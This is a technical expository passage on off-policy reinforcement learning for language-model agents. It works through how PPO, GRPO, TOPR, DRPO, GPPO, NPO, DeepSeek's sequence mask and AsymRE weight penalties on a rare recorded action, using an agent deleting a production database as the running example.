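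The condition for a stable policy fails for d even when rewards dominate. No rewarded record contains a deletion, so d has a probability of zero under m₊ and a negative probability under m*. Deletion therefore keeps getting rarer for any positive q. The developer wants this, but the effect on the safe actions is a problem.

Suppose the rewarded records contain the three safe actions in their current proportions, 70%, 20% and 10%, and every punished record is a deletion. Once d is negligible, the average push on a safe action's logit is p m₊(b) − (p − q) π(b). The safe actions stop moving relative to each other when this push is the same for all three, which gives

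π(b) = (p m₊(b) − q/3) / (p − q).

If this formula gives an action a negative probability, that action is removed and the calculation continues with the rest. The table shows the final policy when every advantage is +1 or −1.

| Deletions per ten rewarded records | Ask | Inspect | Make a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| 3 | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

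The distortion is small with one deletion per ten rewarded records. With five, the policy ends up always asking for confirmation, even though the rewarded data still outweigh the punished data two to one. A developer who checks only that q stays below p would miss this problem.

These figures assume that the dataset and its advantages never change. In practice, training on fresh attempts could correct an agent that asks too often, and Huo and colleagues note that refreshing the data changes their results. But Le Roux and colleagues found that plain policy gradient without a ratio collapsed when trained on off-policy negative examples, so real training doesn't always correct itself in time.

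Moderate repulsion can help. When Huo and colleagues increased q relative to p in a simulated task, the reward in new situations first rose above what training on rewards alone achieved, then declined, and at the highest settings training collapsed. They had built the task so that the best action lay beyond the rewarded examples, in the direction the penalties pushed. The experiment therefore shows that penalties can add useful information, but not how often they do.

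### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) uses the term "squeezing effect" for the concentration of probability on an already likely output. Most of the evidence comes from DPO, which trains a model to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a rejected response. The gap can widen even if both responses become less likely.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reproduced the effect in Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter model, using a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. It measured how DPO changed the log-probabilities of several kinds of response.

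| Response | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Preferred | −11.90 |
| Rejected | −26.35 |
| Unrelated | −27.55 |
| The model's own most likely response | +5.85 |

The gap between preferred and rejected responses grew by 14.45, so training went well by DPO's measure. But the preferred response became about 150,000 times less likely, and the probability of unrelated responses fell even more than that of the rejected ones. This is the same pattern as in the four-action example, accumulated over many tokens.

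The size of the effect varies a lot between models. On the same dataset, the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On another dataset, it rose by 1.13 for LLaMA-7B. Training on rejected responses can therefore cause a large drop, but does not always do so. The effect on behavior can also be tiny, for instance when one option already has almost all the probability. Mouiche and Bahi applied negative updates to an unlikely class in a simple classifier, and the largest probability moved by only about 0.000003.

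DPO should be gentler than a full-strength penalty, because it reduces the weight on a pair as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports that, in models that process images and text, this reduction is often too weak for rejected responses that are already easy to tell apart from the preferred ones. A full-strength update with a fixed advantage has no such reduction.

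Ren proposes training the model to imitate both responses before DPO, so that the rejected one is no longer so unlikely. In Mouiche and Bahi's comparison this didn't help, and the preferred response still lost 12.20. The remedy would also suit d poorly, because the developer would first have to train the agent to delete databases.

Negative examples can also have a different effect over a whole training run than in a single update. Wang and colleagues checked whether the negative part of the loss, at earlier points in training, pushed models towards or away from the responses they gave once fully trained. When training used only negative examples, the loss consistently pushed towards those final responses. In DPO, negative examples didn't clearly push towards the final responses on new prompts from the training distribution. On related prompts from another dataset, they pushed away from those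 responses early in training and towards them later. In PPO and GRPO, they mostly offset the positive updates. The four-action example is therefore a better guide to training on recorded deletions alone than to a large run that mixes positive and negative examples.

Peng and colleagues found something similar in models trained on mathematics. When the models trained only on incorrect answers, probability still concentrated on the top candidate, but more slowly than with GRPO. The models had generated those answers themselves, so many of the punished tokens had high probability, and punishing a top candidate spreads probability out. Training on records of d would not have this benefit.

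### Unlikely tokens dominate the update

The gradient for d is bounded, but it can be much larger than those for the surrounding tokens, as in the earlier token-by-token example.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, extend this from the logits to the network's layers. They assume that no layer magnifies or shrinks signals beyond fixed limits. The size of the gradient that a single token produces at any layer then lies between two constant multiples of (1 − π) times the token's weight in the loss. The gradient at d is therefore bounded throughout the network, but close to the largest that any token with the same advantage can produce.

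They then measured the consequences in a 7-billion-parameter model that GRPO was training on logic puzzles. When the update used only tokens with a probability below 0.25, the changes across all tokens looked much like those from a full update. Tokens with a probability above 0.75 changed more in this update than in an update that used only them. In a full update, slightly fewer than half of the rewarded tokens above 0.75 became more likely, which is no better than chance.

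On-policy training almost never samples a token with a probability of one in a million. But a developer who inserts records of the deletion d into a batch decides how often such a token appears, and each occurrence has a nearly maximal gradient. These gradients then compete with those from the rewarded tokens for asking, inspecting and making a backup.

Yang and colleagues tested two remedies. Advantage Reweighting multiplies each advantage by απ + (1 − α), so unlikely tokens get a smaller weight. The reduction is mild: at α = 0.3, which they used for the puzzles, d would still have a weight of 0.7. Low-Probability Token Isolation, or Lopti, first updates on tokens with a probability of at most 0.5, then on the more likely ones. If the first step lowers the probability of a rewarded likely token, that token has a larger gradient in the second step, which can restore some of the lost probability.

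On the puzzles, Advantage Reweighting improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance by 35.9% relative to GRPO, Lopti improved it by 38.5%, and the two together improved it by 46.2%. On math problems, the gains were only about one percentage point. Training collapsed when Lopti updated the likely tokens first. For recorded deletions, this suggests penalizing d before training on the safe actions, but the repair works only if the batch contains rewarded examples of those actions. Yang and colleagues trained on the model's own recent answers and counted tokens with probabilities up to 0.25 as unlikely, so they didn't test the effect of repeatedly inserting a one-in-a-million token.

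### How the penalty spreads to other situations

So far, the trainer has adjusted four logits in a single situation, but in a shared network the penalty also changes what the agent does in other situations. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a formula for this to study over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. To a first approximation, the change in a new situation depends on three factors:

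- the push on the logits in the training situation
- the similarity of the two situations, measured by how much the same parameters affect the logits in both
- the softmax in the new situation, which turns the logit changes into changes in probability

Suppose half of each logit change carries over to two other situations. In one, a misleading error message makes the agent delete the production database 1% of the time. In the other, a user has asked the agent to delete a temporary table, and the agent deletes it 60% of the time, asks for confirmation 30% and inspects the data 10%. The table shows the effect of one full-strength update on d in the original situation.

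| Situation | Deletion before | Deletion after |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded fault | 0.0001% | 0.00002% |
| Misleading error message | 1% | 0.46% |
| User asks to delete a temporary table | 60% | 40% |

A developer would hope for the drop from 1% to 0.46%, which could matter far more in practice than the change in the recorded situation. But the same update makes the agent much worse at a legitimate task, and the developer can't avoid that damage unless the network represents the situations differently enough. The damage would at least show up quickly in tests on ordinary deletion tasks, while confirming the drop from 1% to 0.46% takes thousands of attempts.

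*Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* (2025) provides some direct evidence of this spread in agents. Liu, Wu and colleagues took a single gradient step on one recorded action in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and measured how the probabilities of other recorded actions changed. These probabilities changed noticeably, most of all for the same action in a different context. They also found that steps in ALFWorld resemble each other much more than solutions to school mathematics problems do, so experiments on mathematics may underestimate how far a penalty on a tool call would spread.

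Spread can also raise the probability of a bad action. In the same simulation, the agent often repeated useless actions. These repetitions were more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, so their average advantage should have been negative. Yet the share of repetitions that the agent made consistently, at least five times in ten trials, grew during training. Liu and colleagues use a three-action model to argue that squeezing can't explain this, because good actions should still gain on bad ones. They argue instead that rewards for good actions also strengthened similar bad ones.

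In their model, on-policy training only weakly discourages rare disasters. If an agent takes a bad action with probability q, and the action adds r to the risk of failure, training pushes against it with an average strength of r × q × (1 − q). For d, with r = 1, that is one in a million. Suppose rewards for similar tool calls push the probability of deletion up with a constant strength of 0.001. The two forces balance only once that probability reaches about one in a thousand. Liu and colleagues call any probability below 0.5 safe, because the correction there grows with the probability, but that threshold is far too high for a catastrophic action. A full-strength penalty on recorded deletions would supply a correction before the agent starts deleting databases.

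Training the network to distinguish good actions from bad ones more sharply could keep the benefit of this spread and reduce the damage. Liu and colleagues trained agents to classify actions as good or bad alongside their normal GRPO training. In ALFWorld, the average success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 80.8% to 86.5%, and its success rate on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 69.7% to 81.5%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 89.7% to 92.0%. As intended, the influence between actions with the same label also grew relative to the influence between good and bad ones. Some of the improvement may come from the extra labels, part of which a stronger model supplied. They measured success at household tasks, so it is unclear whether the method would keep a penalty on deleting a production database from affecting the deletion of a temporary table.

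## Weights between zero and full strength

The rules described so far give a recorded deletion a weight of zero, two in a million or one. Each rule uses a function w(ρ) to turn the importance ratio into a weight, and the record then moves the parameters in the direction w(ρ) A ∇log π(a). Importance weighting uses w(ρ) = ρ, and a full-strength update uses w(ρ) = 1. A developer can also choose a function between these two that shrinks much more slowly than the ratio as deletion becomes rarer.

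### TOPR's four limits

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, or TOPR, weights rewarded and punished responses differently. (REINFORCE is the original name of the plain policy gradient.) Le Roux and colleagues start from a general rule with a floor a and a cap b on the ratio:

w(ρ) = min(max(ρ, a), b).

They use one pair of limits, a₊ and b₊, for rewarded responses and another, a₋ and b₋, for punished ones. Several familiar methods are special cases of this rule, and the last column of the table applies each to d.

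| Method | a₊ | b₊ | a₋ | b₋ | Weight on d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate rewarded responses only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full-strength updates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance weighting | 0 | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | 0.000002 |
| Truncated importance weighting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.000002 |
| TOPR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.000002 |

TOPR trains on rewarded responses at full strength, so the model can quickly learn good responses that it rarely produces. It weights punished responses by the importance ratio, capped at 1, so it silences d just as V-trace does. The ratio is the product of the per-token ratios over the whole response.

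TOPR sets no floor on the weight of punished responses. With a floor, the weight would stay constant once the ratio fell below it, and the loss would have no lower bound, as at full strength. According to Proposition 3.2 of the TOPR paper, the objective, which is the loss with its sign reversed, has an upper limit if the floor a₋ is zero, but has none for any positive a₋ as long as some response has a negative reward.

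Le Roux and colleagues' conclusion that any positive floor must eventually ruin the model seems too strong. At full strength, five deletions for every ten rewarded records made the agent always ask for confirmation. If each deletion instead had a weight of 0.01, the logit of d would still fall forever, but the probabilities of the safe actions would settle at 70.2%, 19.9% and 9.9%, almost exactly their shares in the rewarded data. In a real network, the falling logit could do damage because the same parameters produce other logits. But the damage would build up about a hundred times more slowly than at full strength, and a developer could stop training long before it mattered.

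### Weights that keep the loss bounded

A bounded loss doesn't require a weight as small as the ratio. Since ∇log π(a) equals ∇ρ / ρ, a penalty with A = −1 and weight w(ρ) follows a loss whose slope with respect to ρ is w(ρ) / ρ. Further training on the same record can therefore lower the loss by at most

∫ w(x) / x dx, taken from x = 0 to the current ratio ρ.

With importance weighting, this integral is ρ, which is 0.000002 for d. With any constant weight, it is infinite, which is the unbounded case in Proposition 3.2. With the weight w(ρ) = ρ^α, where α > 0, it is ρ^α / α, which is finite.

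The loss can still be unbounded if the weight falls to zero too slowly. For example, the weight 1 / (1 + log(1/ρ)) is 0.071 for d and approaches zero as deletion becomes rarer, but its integral over log(1/ρ) is infinite. Squaring the weight makes the integral finite and lowers the weight for d to 0.005.

The table shows how different powers affect d. The last column gives the number of full-sized records (A = −1, step size 1) needed to reduce π(d) from one in a million to one in a billion. It uses the earlier result that each unit of penalty lowers the log-odds of d by 1.33 to 2.

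| Weight | Value at d | Most the loss can still fall, per record | Records of d needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 250–375 million |
| ρ^0.5 | 0.0014 | 0.0028 | 22,000–32,000 |
| ρ^0.25 | 0.038 | 0.15 | 250–370 |
| ρ^0.1 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 18–28 |
| 1 | 1 | no limit | 4–5 |

Huo and colleagues prove that when the importance weight is raised to a power α, 1/π(d)^α grows by a roughly fixed amount per record. Ordinary importance weighting is the case α = 1. After t records, π(d) is roughly proportional to t^(−1/α), which is polynomial decay, whereas full-strength updates produce exponential decay. Each thousandfold reduction in π(d) takes about 5.6 times as many records as the one before it with α = 0.25, and about 32 times as many with α = 0.5.

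### Effects on the safe actions

If the data contained only records of d, a smaller weight would not protect the agent's safe behavior. It shortens each step without changing its direction, so when the steps are small, the policy follows the same path more slowly. By the time the probability of deletion reached one in a billion, the agent would still ask for confirmation about 98% of the time.

A smaller weight helps when the batches also contain rewarded examples, which can then restore the probabilities of the safe actions. The table shows where those probabilities would settle if the weight on d stayed constant. It uses the earlier mixture of five deletions per ten rewarded records, in which 70% of the rewarded actions are asking, 20% are inspecting and 10% are making a backup.

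| Weight on d | Ask | Inspect | Make a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 0.42 | 79.9% | 16.4% | 3.7% |
| 0.27 | 75.7% | 17.9% | 6.4% |
| 0.038 | 70.7% | 19.7% | 9.6% |

A taper also keeps lowering the weight as deletion becomes rarer, so the proportions of the safe actions gradually return to those in the rewarded data. A constant weight of 0.8 would keep these proportions distorted for as long as the records stayed in the mixture.

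If the weight is too small, however, other updates can overwhelm the penalty. In the earlier example, rewards for similar tool calls pushed the logit of d up with a constant strength of 0.001. Suppose 1% of the training records are deletions. The penalty then has an average strength of 0.01 × ρ^α, which balances the upward push when ρ^α is 0.1. At that point, the agent would delete the database in 5% of such situations with α = 1, 0.5% with α = 0.5, one in 20,000 with α = 0.25, and one in 20 billion with α = 0.1.

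This suggests a way to choose α. To hold an action at or below a ratio ρ, the power must satisfy

α ≤ log(share of records / upward push) / log(1/ρ).

To keep d at one in a million in this example, α could be at most about 0.18. To calculate this limit, a developer would have to estimate the upward push on d by tracking π(d) during training without the records. If nothing pushes d up, even a very small weight is enough to keep it rare.

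### Tapers that don't need the behavior policy

A power of ρ still requires μ(d), which a human tester's edit doesn't have. Dynamic Remoteness-Aware Policy Optimization, or DRPO, the method of Huo and colleagues, avoids this by comparing π(a) with a threshold probability π₀ that the developer chooses:

w(a) = min(1, (π(a) / π₀)^α).

A penalty has full strength when the current policy's probability of the punished response is above the threshold π₀, and below π₀ it shrinks in proportion to that probability raised to the power α. With π₀ = 0.001 and α = 0.25, d gets a weight of 0.18. If π₀ is μ(a) and α is 1, the formula becomes TOPR's rule for punished responses.

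For responses with many tokens, Huo and colleagues average the surprisal, −log π, over the tokens. As with LGPO's gate, averaging can hide a rare dangerous word. The earlier 20-token call containing "delete" has the same average surprisal as a call in which every token has a probability of one half. Even with no full-strength region and α = 1, the "delete" call would keep a weight of 0.5. A developer who wants to penalize d may welcome that weight, though it depends on the length of the call.

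Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares the current model with a reference model. Ruiqi Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed it in 2024 as a way to make a language model forget selected text. For each piece of unwanted text, training minimizes

(2/β) log(1 + ρ^β),

where ρ is now the current model's probability of the text divided by the reference model's. The resulting weight is 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β), which for small ratios is about twice a power of the ratio. With β = 0.1 and the red team's model as the reference, d gets a weight of about 0.42.

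The usual reference, however, is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The ratio for d and the weight then both start at 1. The weight falls to 0.67 once training has made d a thousand times rarer, and to 0.40 once d is a million times rarer. The loss remains bounded and can fall by at most about 13.9 per record. NPO therefore starts with a full-strength penalty on d, however rare d is, and weakens it only as training makes d rarer.

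The same change of reference would make TOPR's penalty effective. If the denominator were the agent's starting probability of one in a million instead of μ(d) = 0.5, the first record of d would have a weight of 1. Lowering the agent's probability of d to one in a billion would then take 500 to 750 records instead of at least 250 million. So for a foreign record, the choice of denominator can matter more than the shape of the taper. The copy of the agent that supplies the denominator has to stay frozen, because refreshing it would reset the ratio to 1, as in PPO.

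Like a full-strength update, any weight above the true importance ratio implies a penalty for deletion larger than the recorded 1. The implied penalty is the weight divided by that ratio. With μ in the denominator, it is about 700 for w(ρ) = ρ^0.5 and about 19,000 for w(ρ) = ρ^0.25. Before training starts, a developer can use this number to judge whether a taper is reasonable.

### Restoring the gradients that PPO clips

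Other methods keep PPO's clipping limits but let clipped tokens contribute to the gradient. *Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan et al., 2025) introduced Gradient-Preserving clipping Policy Optimization (GPPO), which computes the same loss value as PPO. When PPO's clip would remove a penalty because the ratio is below 1 − ε, GPPO keeps the gradient with a constant weight of 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, d gets a weight of 0.8.

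GPPO uses a stop-gradient, which treats a number as a constant when computing derivatives. It multiplies the clipping limit by ρ / sg(ρ), where sg marks the stop-gradient. This fraction always equals 1, so the loss doesn't change, but the loss's derivative is no longer zero. A trainer can also scale the weight down, so a coefficient of 0.5 would give d a weight of 0.4.

Su and colleagues describe these gradients as bounded and mild, which is true of each update. But the constant weight is a floor, so by the argument above the loss has no lower bound. This hardly matters for their own training data, because fresh responses replace the old ones after a few updates, but a permanent set of recorded deletions would keep contributing gradients in every batch. Like PPO, GPPO would give the harmful inspection a weight of 200.

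CISPO, which MiniMax introduced with its M1 model in 2025, limits the ratio and then uses it as a constant multiplier on A ∇log π(a). The weight on a punished token can depend on whether the version of CISPO has a lower limit. In the version that Su and colleagues analyze, the lower limit is 1 − ε, so d again gets 0.8. Without a lower limit, punished tokens get a truncated importance weight, which is 0.000002 for d.

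Some methods boost unlikely tokens only if they are rewarded. ASPO (Asymmetric Importance Sampling Policy Optimization) inverts the ratio on rewarded tokens, so they get more weight when they are unlikely. It leaves the ratio on punished tokens unchanged, so d gets a weight of zero with PPO's clip and 0.000002 without it.

LUFFY, a 2025 method for learning from a stronger model's solutions, replaces the ratio x in the objective with x / (x + γ), where γ is typically 0.1. Differentiating this gives a weight on A ∇log π(a) of

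γx / (x + γ)².

For very small ratios, the weight is about x / γ, or ten times the importance ratio. This can substantially boost a good example with a ratio of 0.01, whose weight rises to about 0.08. But d's weight rises only from 0.000002 to 0.00002. Near zero, the penalty is ten times stronger but still shrinks in proportion to the ratio.

### Experiments with TOPR

In 2025, Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on Llama 3 8B. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, and each solution received a reward of +1 if correct and −1 if incorrect. They then trained the model in a single pass over this fixed set of solutions, with no penalty for drifting from the original model.

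Full-strength updates worked well at first, but performance later collapsed, and most outputs no longer contained the required statement of the answer. PPO made little progress because the importance ratios of most examples soon left its range of 0.8 to 1.2. DPO did better than either, and TOPR did best. On MATH, a set of competition problems, TOPR almost doubled the base model's accuracy. Training only on correct solutions was stable but ended with substantially lower accuracy than TOPR, so penalizing incorrect solutions helped.

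TOPR scored highest when correct solutions made up between 10% and 20% of the total weight, so penalties outweighed rewards by four to nine times at the start of training. For example, if half the solutions are correct, a baseline of 0.8 turns the rewards of +1 and −1 into +0.2 and −1.8, which gives correct solutions 10% of the weight. Full-strength updates would have no stable endpoint at this balance, but TOPR can tolerate it because each penalty fades as the punished response becomes rarer.

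Part of this result may be specific to mathematics. Le Roux and colleagues point out that putting more weight on failures also puts more weight on hard problems, where the model fails most often. When they kept one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the dataset with incorrect ones, GSM8K accuracy reached 79.6% over several rounds of training, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling. This was less effective in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

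The floor for rewarded responses also helped. When penalties dominated, training lowered the probability of correct solutions along with incorrect ones. TOPR could restore the probability of correct solutions because they kept a weight of 1, whereas truncated importance weighting gave them less weight as they became less likely. Truncated importance weighting was more sensitive to the composition of the data, but its best score across all settings was slightly higher than TOPR's.

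At the default settings, plain importance weighting performed as well as TOPR, although its gradients grew during training. It did worse than TOPR when the researchers raised the share of incorrect solutions from about 33% to 60% and loosened the limit on gradient size from 1 to 100. By the end, 31% of the reasoning from the model trained with plain importance weighting was bad, compared with 12% for the base model. TOPR's results also got worse with these changes, but it still improved on the base model. This supports capping large ratios, but d has the opposite problem, a ratio that is too small.

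Every ratio in these tests started at 1, because μ was the model itself at the beginning of each round. Le Roux and colleagues don't report the range of ratios, noting only that most examples soon left PPO's limits. They warn that using a different model as μ seems to pose numerical challenges. Their most striking success with penalties was on a common mistake. A model they trained to check solutions initially gave unreadable verdicts 34.2% of the time, and TOPR reduced this to 0.9%. Because the model often made this mistake itself, the result is weak evidence about a mistake it makes once in a million attempts.

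### Experiments with DRPO and GPPO

Huo and colleagues tested a case closer to foreign data. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on a four-number version of Countdown. For each of 6,000 training puzzles, a program rather than a language model generated a correct solution and between 9 and 16 different wrong expressions. Every method reused this fixed set throughout training.

DRPO solved 15.7% of unseen puzzles at least once in eight attempts. A variant of TOPR solved 14.4%, as did AsymRE, which rebalances rewards and penalties through the baseline. DPO solved 8.5%, and 66% of its answers were valid expressions, compared with over 99% for the other three. The TOPR variant estimated its denominator with a separately fitted model, so its result is not a direct test of the original method.

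When the researchers changed only the weight on wrong expressions, the exponential taper again came first.

| Weight on wrong expressions | Puzzles solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| Zero | 14.0% |
| Same reduction for all | 14.2% |
| Slow taper (reciprocal-linear) | 13.6% |
| Faster taper (reciprocal-quadratic) | 14.5% |
| DRPO's exponential taper | 15.7% |

These are the best results from tuning runs with two random seeds each, so the smaller differences could easily be noise. On simulated robots, DRPO scored a total of 698.8 over nine datasets, against 698.5 for the best published method in the comparison. However, the paper describes some of those runs as still pending, and the robots used Gaussian policies, whose gradients behave differently.

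The program that wrote the expressions assigns no probabilities to tokens, so these examples have no true importance ratio, but a rough calculation shows how unlikely they could be under the model. Four numbers can be arranged in 24 orders, with 64 choices of operators and 5 ways to place brackets, which makes 7,680 expressions. A model that chose evenly among them would give each a probability of about 0.00013, or 130 times that of d. Countdown is therefore the most relevant of these experiments, and it suggests that a model trained with a taper can learn from unlikely examples it didn't write. However, a wrong sum does little harm, and the test measured success at puzzles, not whether any particular wrong expression became rarer.

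Su and colleagues tested GPPO on stale data by training a reasoning model on mathematics with eight updates per batch. Each example was therefore at most seven updates old, and its importance ratio would usually have stayed fairly close to 1. GPPO outperformed a version of GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit on both a mathematics competition and a set of programming problems. Training remained stable, with most gradient sizes between 0.05 and 0.08 for both methods.

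GPPO also restores gradients for rewarded tokens with large ratios, so the comparison can't show how much the penalties contributed. The comparison with CISPO can't show it either, because under Su and colleagues' formulas, both methods give the same weight to punished tokens with low ratios. GPPO did somewhat better than CISPO, but the difference must come from other tokens or from chance.

Su and colleagues argue that clipping slows learning from failures because the model has to produce a similar bad response again before training can correct it further. This only delays learning from stale data, but for a deletion that the agent produces once in a million attempts, the wait could last the entire training run. Their argument is therefore stronger for d than for the data they tested, but their tests don't show whether a constant weight of 0.8 would be safe for d.

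### The weight each rule gives to d

The table compares the rules at a ratio of 0.000002. For each rule, the implied cost is the deletion penalty that would make plain importance weighting push as hard as that rule does.

| Rule for negative examples | Weight on d | Implied cost of a deletion | Loss bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO; ASPO with PPO's clip | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Importance weighting; TOPR; CISPO without a lower limit | 0.000002 | 1 | yes |
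| LUFFY's shaping function, γ = 0.1 | 0.00002 | 10 | yes |
| ρ^0.5 | 0.0014 | 700 | yes |
| ρ^0.25 | 0.038 | 19,000 | yes |
| DRPO, threshold 0.001 and α = 0.25 | 0.18 | 89,000 | yes |
| NPO, β = 0.1, red team's model as reference | 0.42 | 210,000 | yes |
| GPPO; CISPO with a lower limit of 0.8 | 0.8 | 400,000 | no |
| NPO, starting copy as reference | 1 at first, then falling | 500,000 at first | yes |
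| Full-strength update | 1 | 500,000 | no |

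## Discarding or down-weighting remote negative examples

Some training methods deliberately give little or no weight to remote negative examples, which the current policy is much less likely to produce than the policy that generated them. The argument for this is that a model learns little from another policy's failures, and that training on them can damage what it already does well.

### DeepSeek-V3.2's sequence mask

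The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a method called Off-Policy Sequence Masking, which it describes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The method multiplies the reward term of GRPO's objective by a mask M. For a response of T tokens,

M = 0 if A < 0 and (1/T) Σ log(μ(token) / π(token)) > δ

M = 1 otherwise.

The sum runs over the tokens of the response. Its average estimates the KL divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how far apart they are. The trainer chooses the threshold δ. μ is the probability reported by the software that generated the response, so numerical differences between that software and the training software also affect the mask.

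In the earlier 20-token call where only "delete" is unusual, that token contributes log(500,000), or 13.1, and the other tokens contribute nothing. The average is 0.66, the same as if every token were about half as likely under the current policy. DeepSeek gives no value for δ, but a threshold meant for slightly stale data would almost certainly be below 0.66.

PPO's clip already removes the gradient from "delete". The mask also removes the penalty from the harmless tokens around it, such as the name of the database tool. For a recorded deletion, adding the mask is better than using PPO's clip alone, which penalizes only those harmless tokens, but the record still doesn't discourage deletion.

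DeepSeek masks only negative examples, based on the intuition that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while failures that are far off-policy can mislead or destabilize it. The earlier result that repeated rewards weaken but repeated penalties don't also supports treating positive and negative examples differently. DeepSeek reports that the mask improved stability in "certain training scenarios", but gives no figures for the improvement.

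Learning from one's own mistakes can't correct a mistake that never occurs in training. DeepSeek recommends generating training responses with top-p or top-k sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens, partly to keep them from becoming training targets. The agent would then never produce d in the recorded situation during training, but it could still do so after deployment if its users sampled without this restriction.

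Misleading examples are also less of a concern with a recorded deletion than with a wrong mathematical solution, where many of the penalized steps may be correct. A developer with a recorded deletion knows which call caused the damage and can penalize only that call.

A masked record can even make deletion more likely. The mask applies only to the reward term, so a penalty for drifting from a reference model still acts on the masked tokens. Suppose the reference model gives d a probability of one in a million, and other training has lowered π(d) to one in a billion. With K3, a common estimator of this penalty, each record of d would push π(d) back up with a weight about 1,000 times the penalty's coefficient. DeepSeek warns that these weights are unbounded and multiplies the estimator by the importance ratio, which reduces the factor of 1,000 to about 0.00000001. A developer who uses the ordinary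 estimator should leave masked records out of the batch.

### Masking rewarded responses too

*CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a mask should apply only to failures. Its mask, Cancellation-Aware Response Masking, normally drops remote responses whether they were rewarded or punished. It averages the absolute values of the log-ratios, whereas DeepSeek's mask averages the signed values. In DeepSeek's average, a token that has become ten times more likely cancels out one that has become ten times less likely, so a response can be kept even though many of its token probabilities have changed a lot.

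The comparison used Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. The table shows its accuracy on three years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The figures without a mask come from the paper's main results.

| Responses that the mask drops | AIME | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 38.5% |
| Remote failures only | 60.3% | 42.2% |
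| Remote failures and remote successes | 75.6% | 50.6% |

Both masked versions drop remote failures, so the gap between them, 15 points on AIME and 8 on LiveCodeBench, measures the benefit of also dropping remote successes, not whether remote failures are useful. The comparison with no mask is more relevant to that question, but its results conflict, since dropping only the failures lowered the AIME score by 10 points and raised the LiveCodeBench score by 4. The AIME score may have fallen because GRPO's advantages cancel out within each group, and removing only failures leaves the rewards unbalanced. Testing a mask that drops only remote successes would have helped to separate these effects.

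These scores are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers selected each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks. The AIME score of 75.6% also matches none of the four results in the paper's comparison of thresholds, which range from 73.0% to 77.5%. The experiment doesn't directly test DeepSeek's rule either, because it used CARM's absolute average.

In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested a version of DeepSeek's average-based mask that drops both positive and negative responses. It worked best with a threshold of about 0.005. At that threshold, a record longer than about 2,600 tokens would not be masked if only "delete" were unusual. PPO's clip would then leave the penalty only on the harmless tokens.

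*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops a whole response, rewarded or punished, if the KL divergence at any one token exceeds a threshold, so a long response doesn't dilute a single unusual token. For the four-action decision, the divergence is about 6.3, over a hundred times the threshold of 0.05 tested in the paper. The divergence depends on the two policies' full distributions and not on which action was recorded, so the mask would also drop the red team's records of asking for confirmation in the same situation.

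Li and colleagues argue that one strongly divergent token makes the whole response unreliable for estimating the gradient. Their example is a token whose probability fell from 0.9 when the model generated it to 0.001 under the current policy. They give its ratio as about 900, but the ratio is about 0.001, so the token can't produce the huge gradient they warn about. If its advantage were negative, PPO's clipping would reduce its gradient to zero. Their concern does apply to tokens with large ratios.

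They also prove a bound on the error in the training objective, but it holds only if the divergence stays below the threshold in every situation the model can reach, in which case the mask drops nothing. In their mathematics tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, masking kept training stable, while PPO's clip made the instability worse.

### Lowering the baseline

Another approach keeps every response but shifts weight from failures to successes. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) uses no importance ratio and defines the advantage as A = r − V, where r is the reward and V is an adjustable baseline. Lowering V gives successes more weight and failures less.

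Arnal and colleagues prove that their method, AsymRE, improves the policy when V is below the expected reward. This is probably because rewards outweigh penalties when V is below the average reward in the data, as discussed earlier. They tested the method on a simulated bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with random rewards, and on language models trained for reasoning. They conclude that off-policy training benefits from focusing more on rewards than on penalties.

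Half of the red team's records are deletions, so their average reward is −0.5. The table shows what happens to d and where the policy ends up if the trainer uses only these records.

| Baseline V | Advantage of a deletion | Advantage of a safe action | Safe actions in the final policy | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | always asks | keeps falling |
| −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 | always asks | keeps falling |
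| −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.9 | asks 84%, makes a backup 16% | keeps falling |
| −1 | 0 | +1 | asks 80%, makes a backup 20% | about 0.3 in a million |
| −1.2 | +0.2 | +1.2 | asks 69%, makes a backup 17% | 14% |

The last row shows a serious danger. If the baseline is below the reward for a deletion, the deletion has a positive advantage and the agent learns to delete the database. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains that lowering the baseline adds a term that makes the model imitate the responses in the data. This is fairly safe if an older copy of the model wrote them, but here the model would be imitating a red team.

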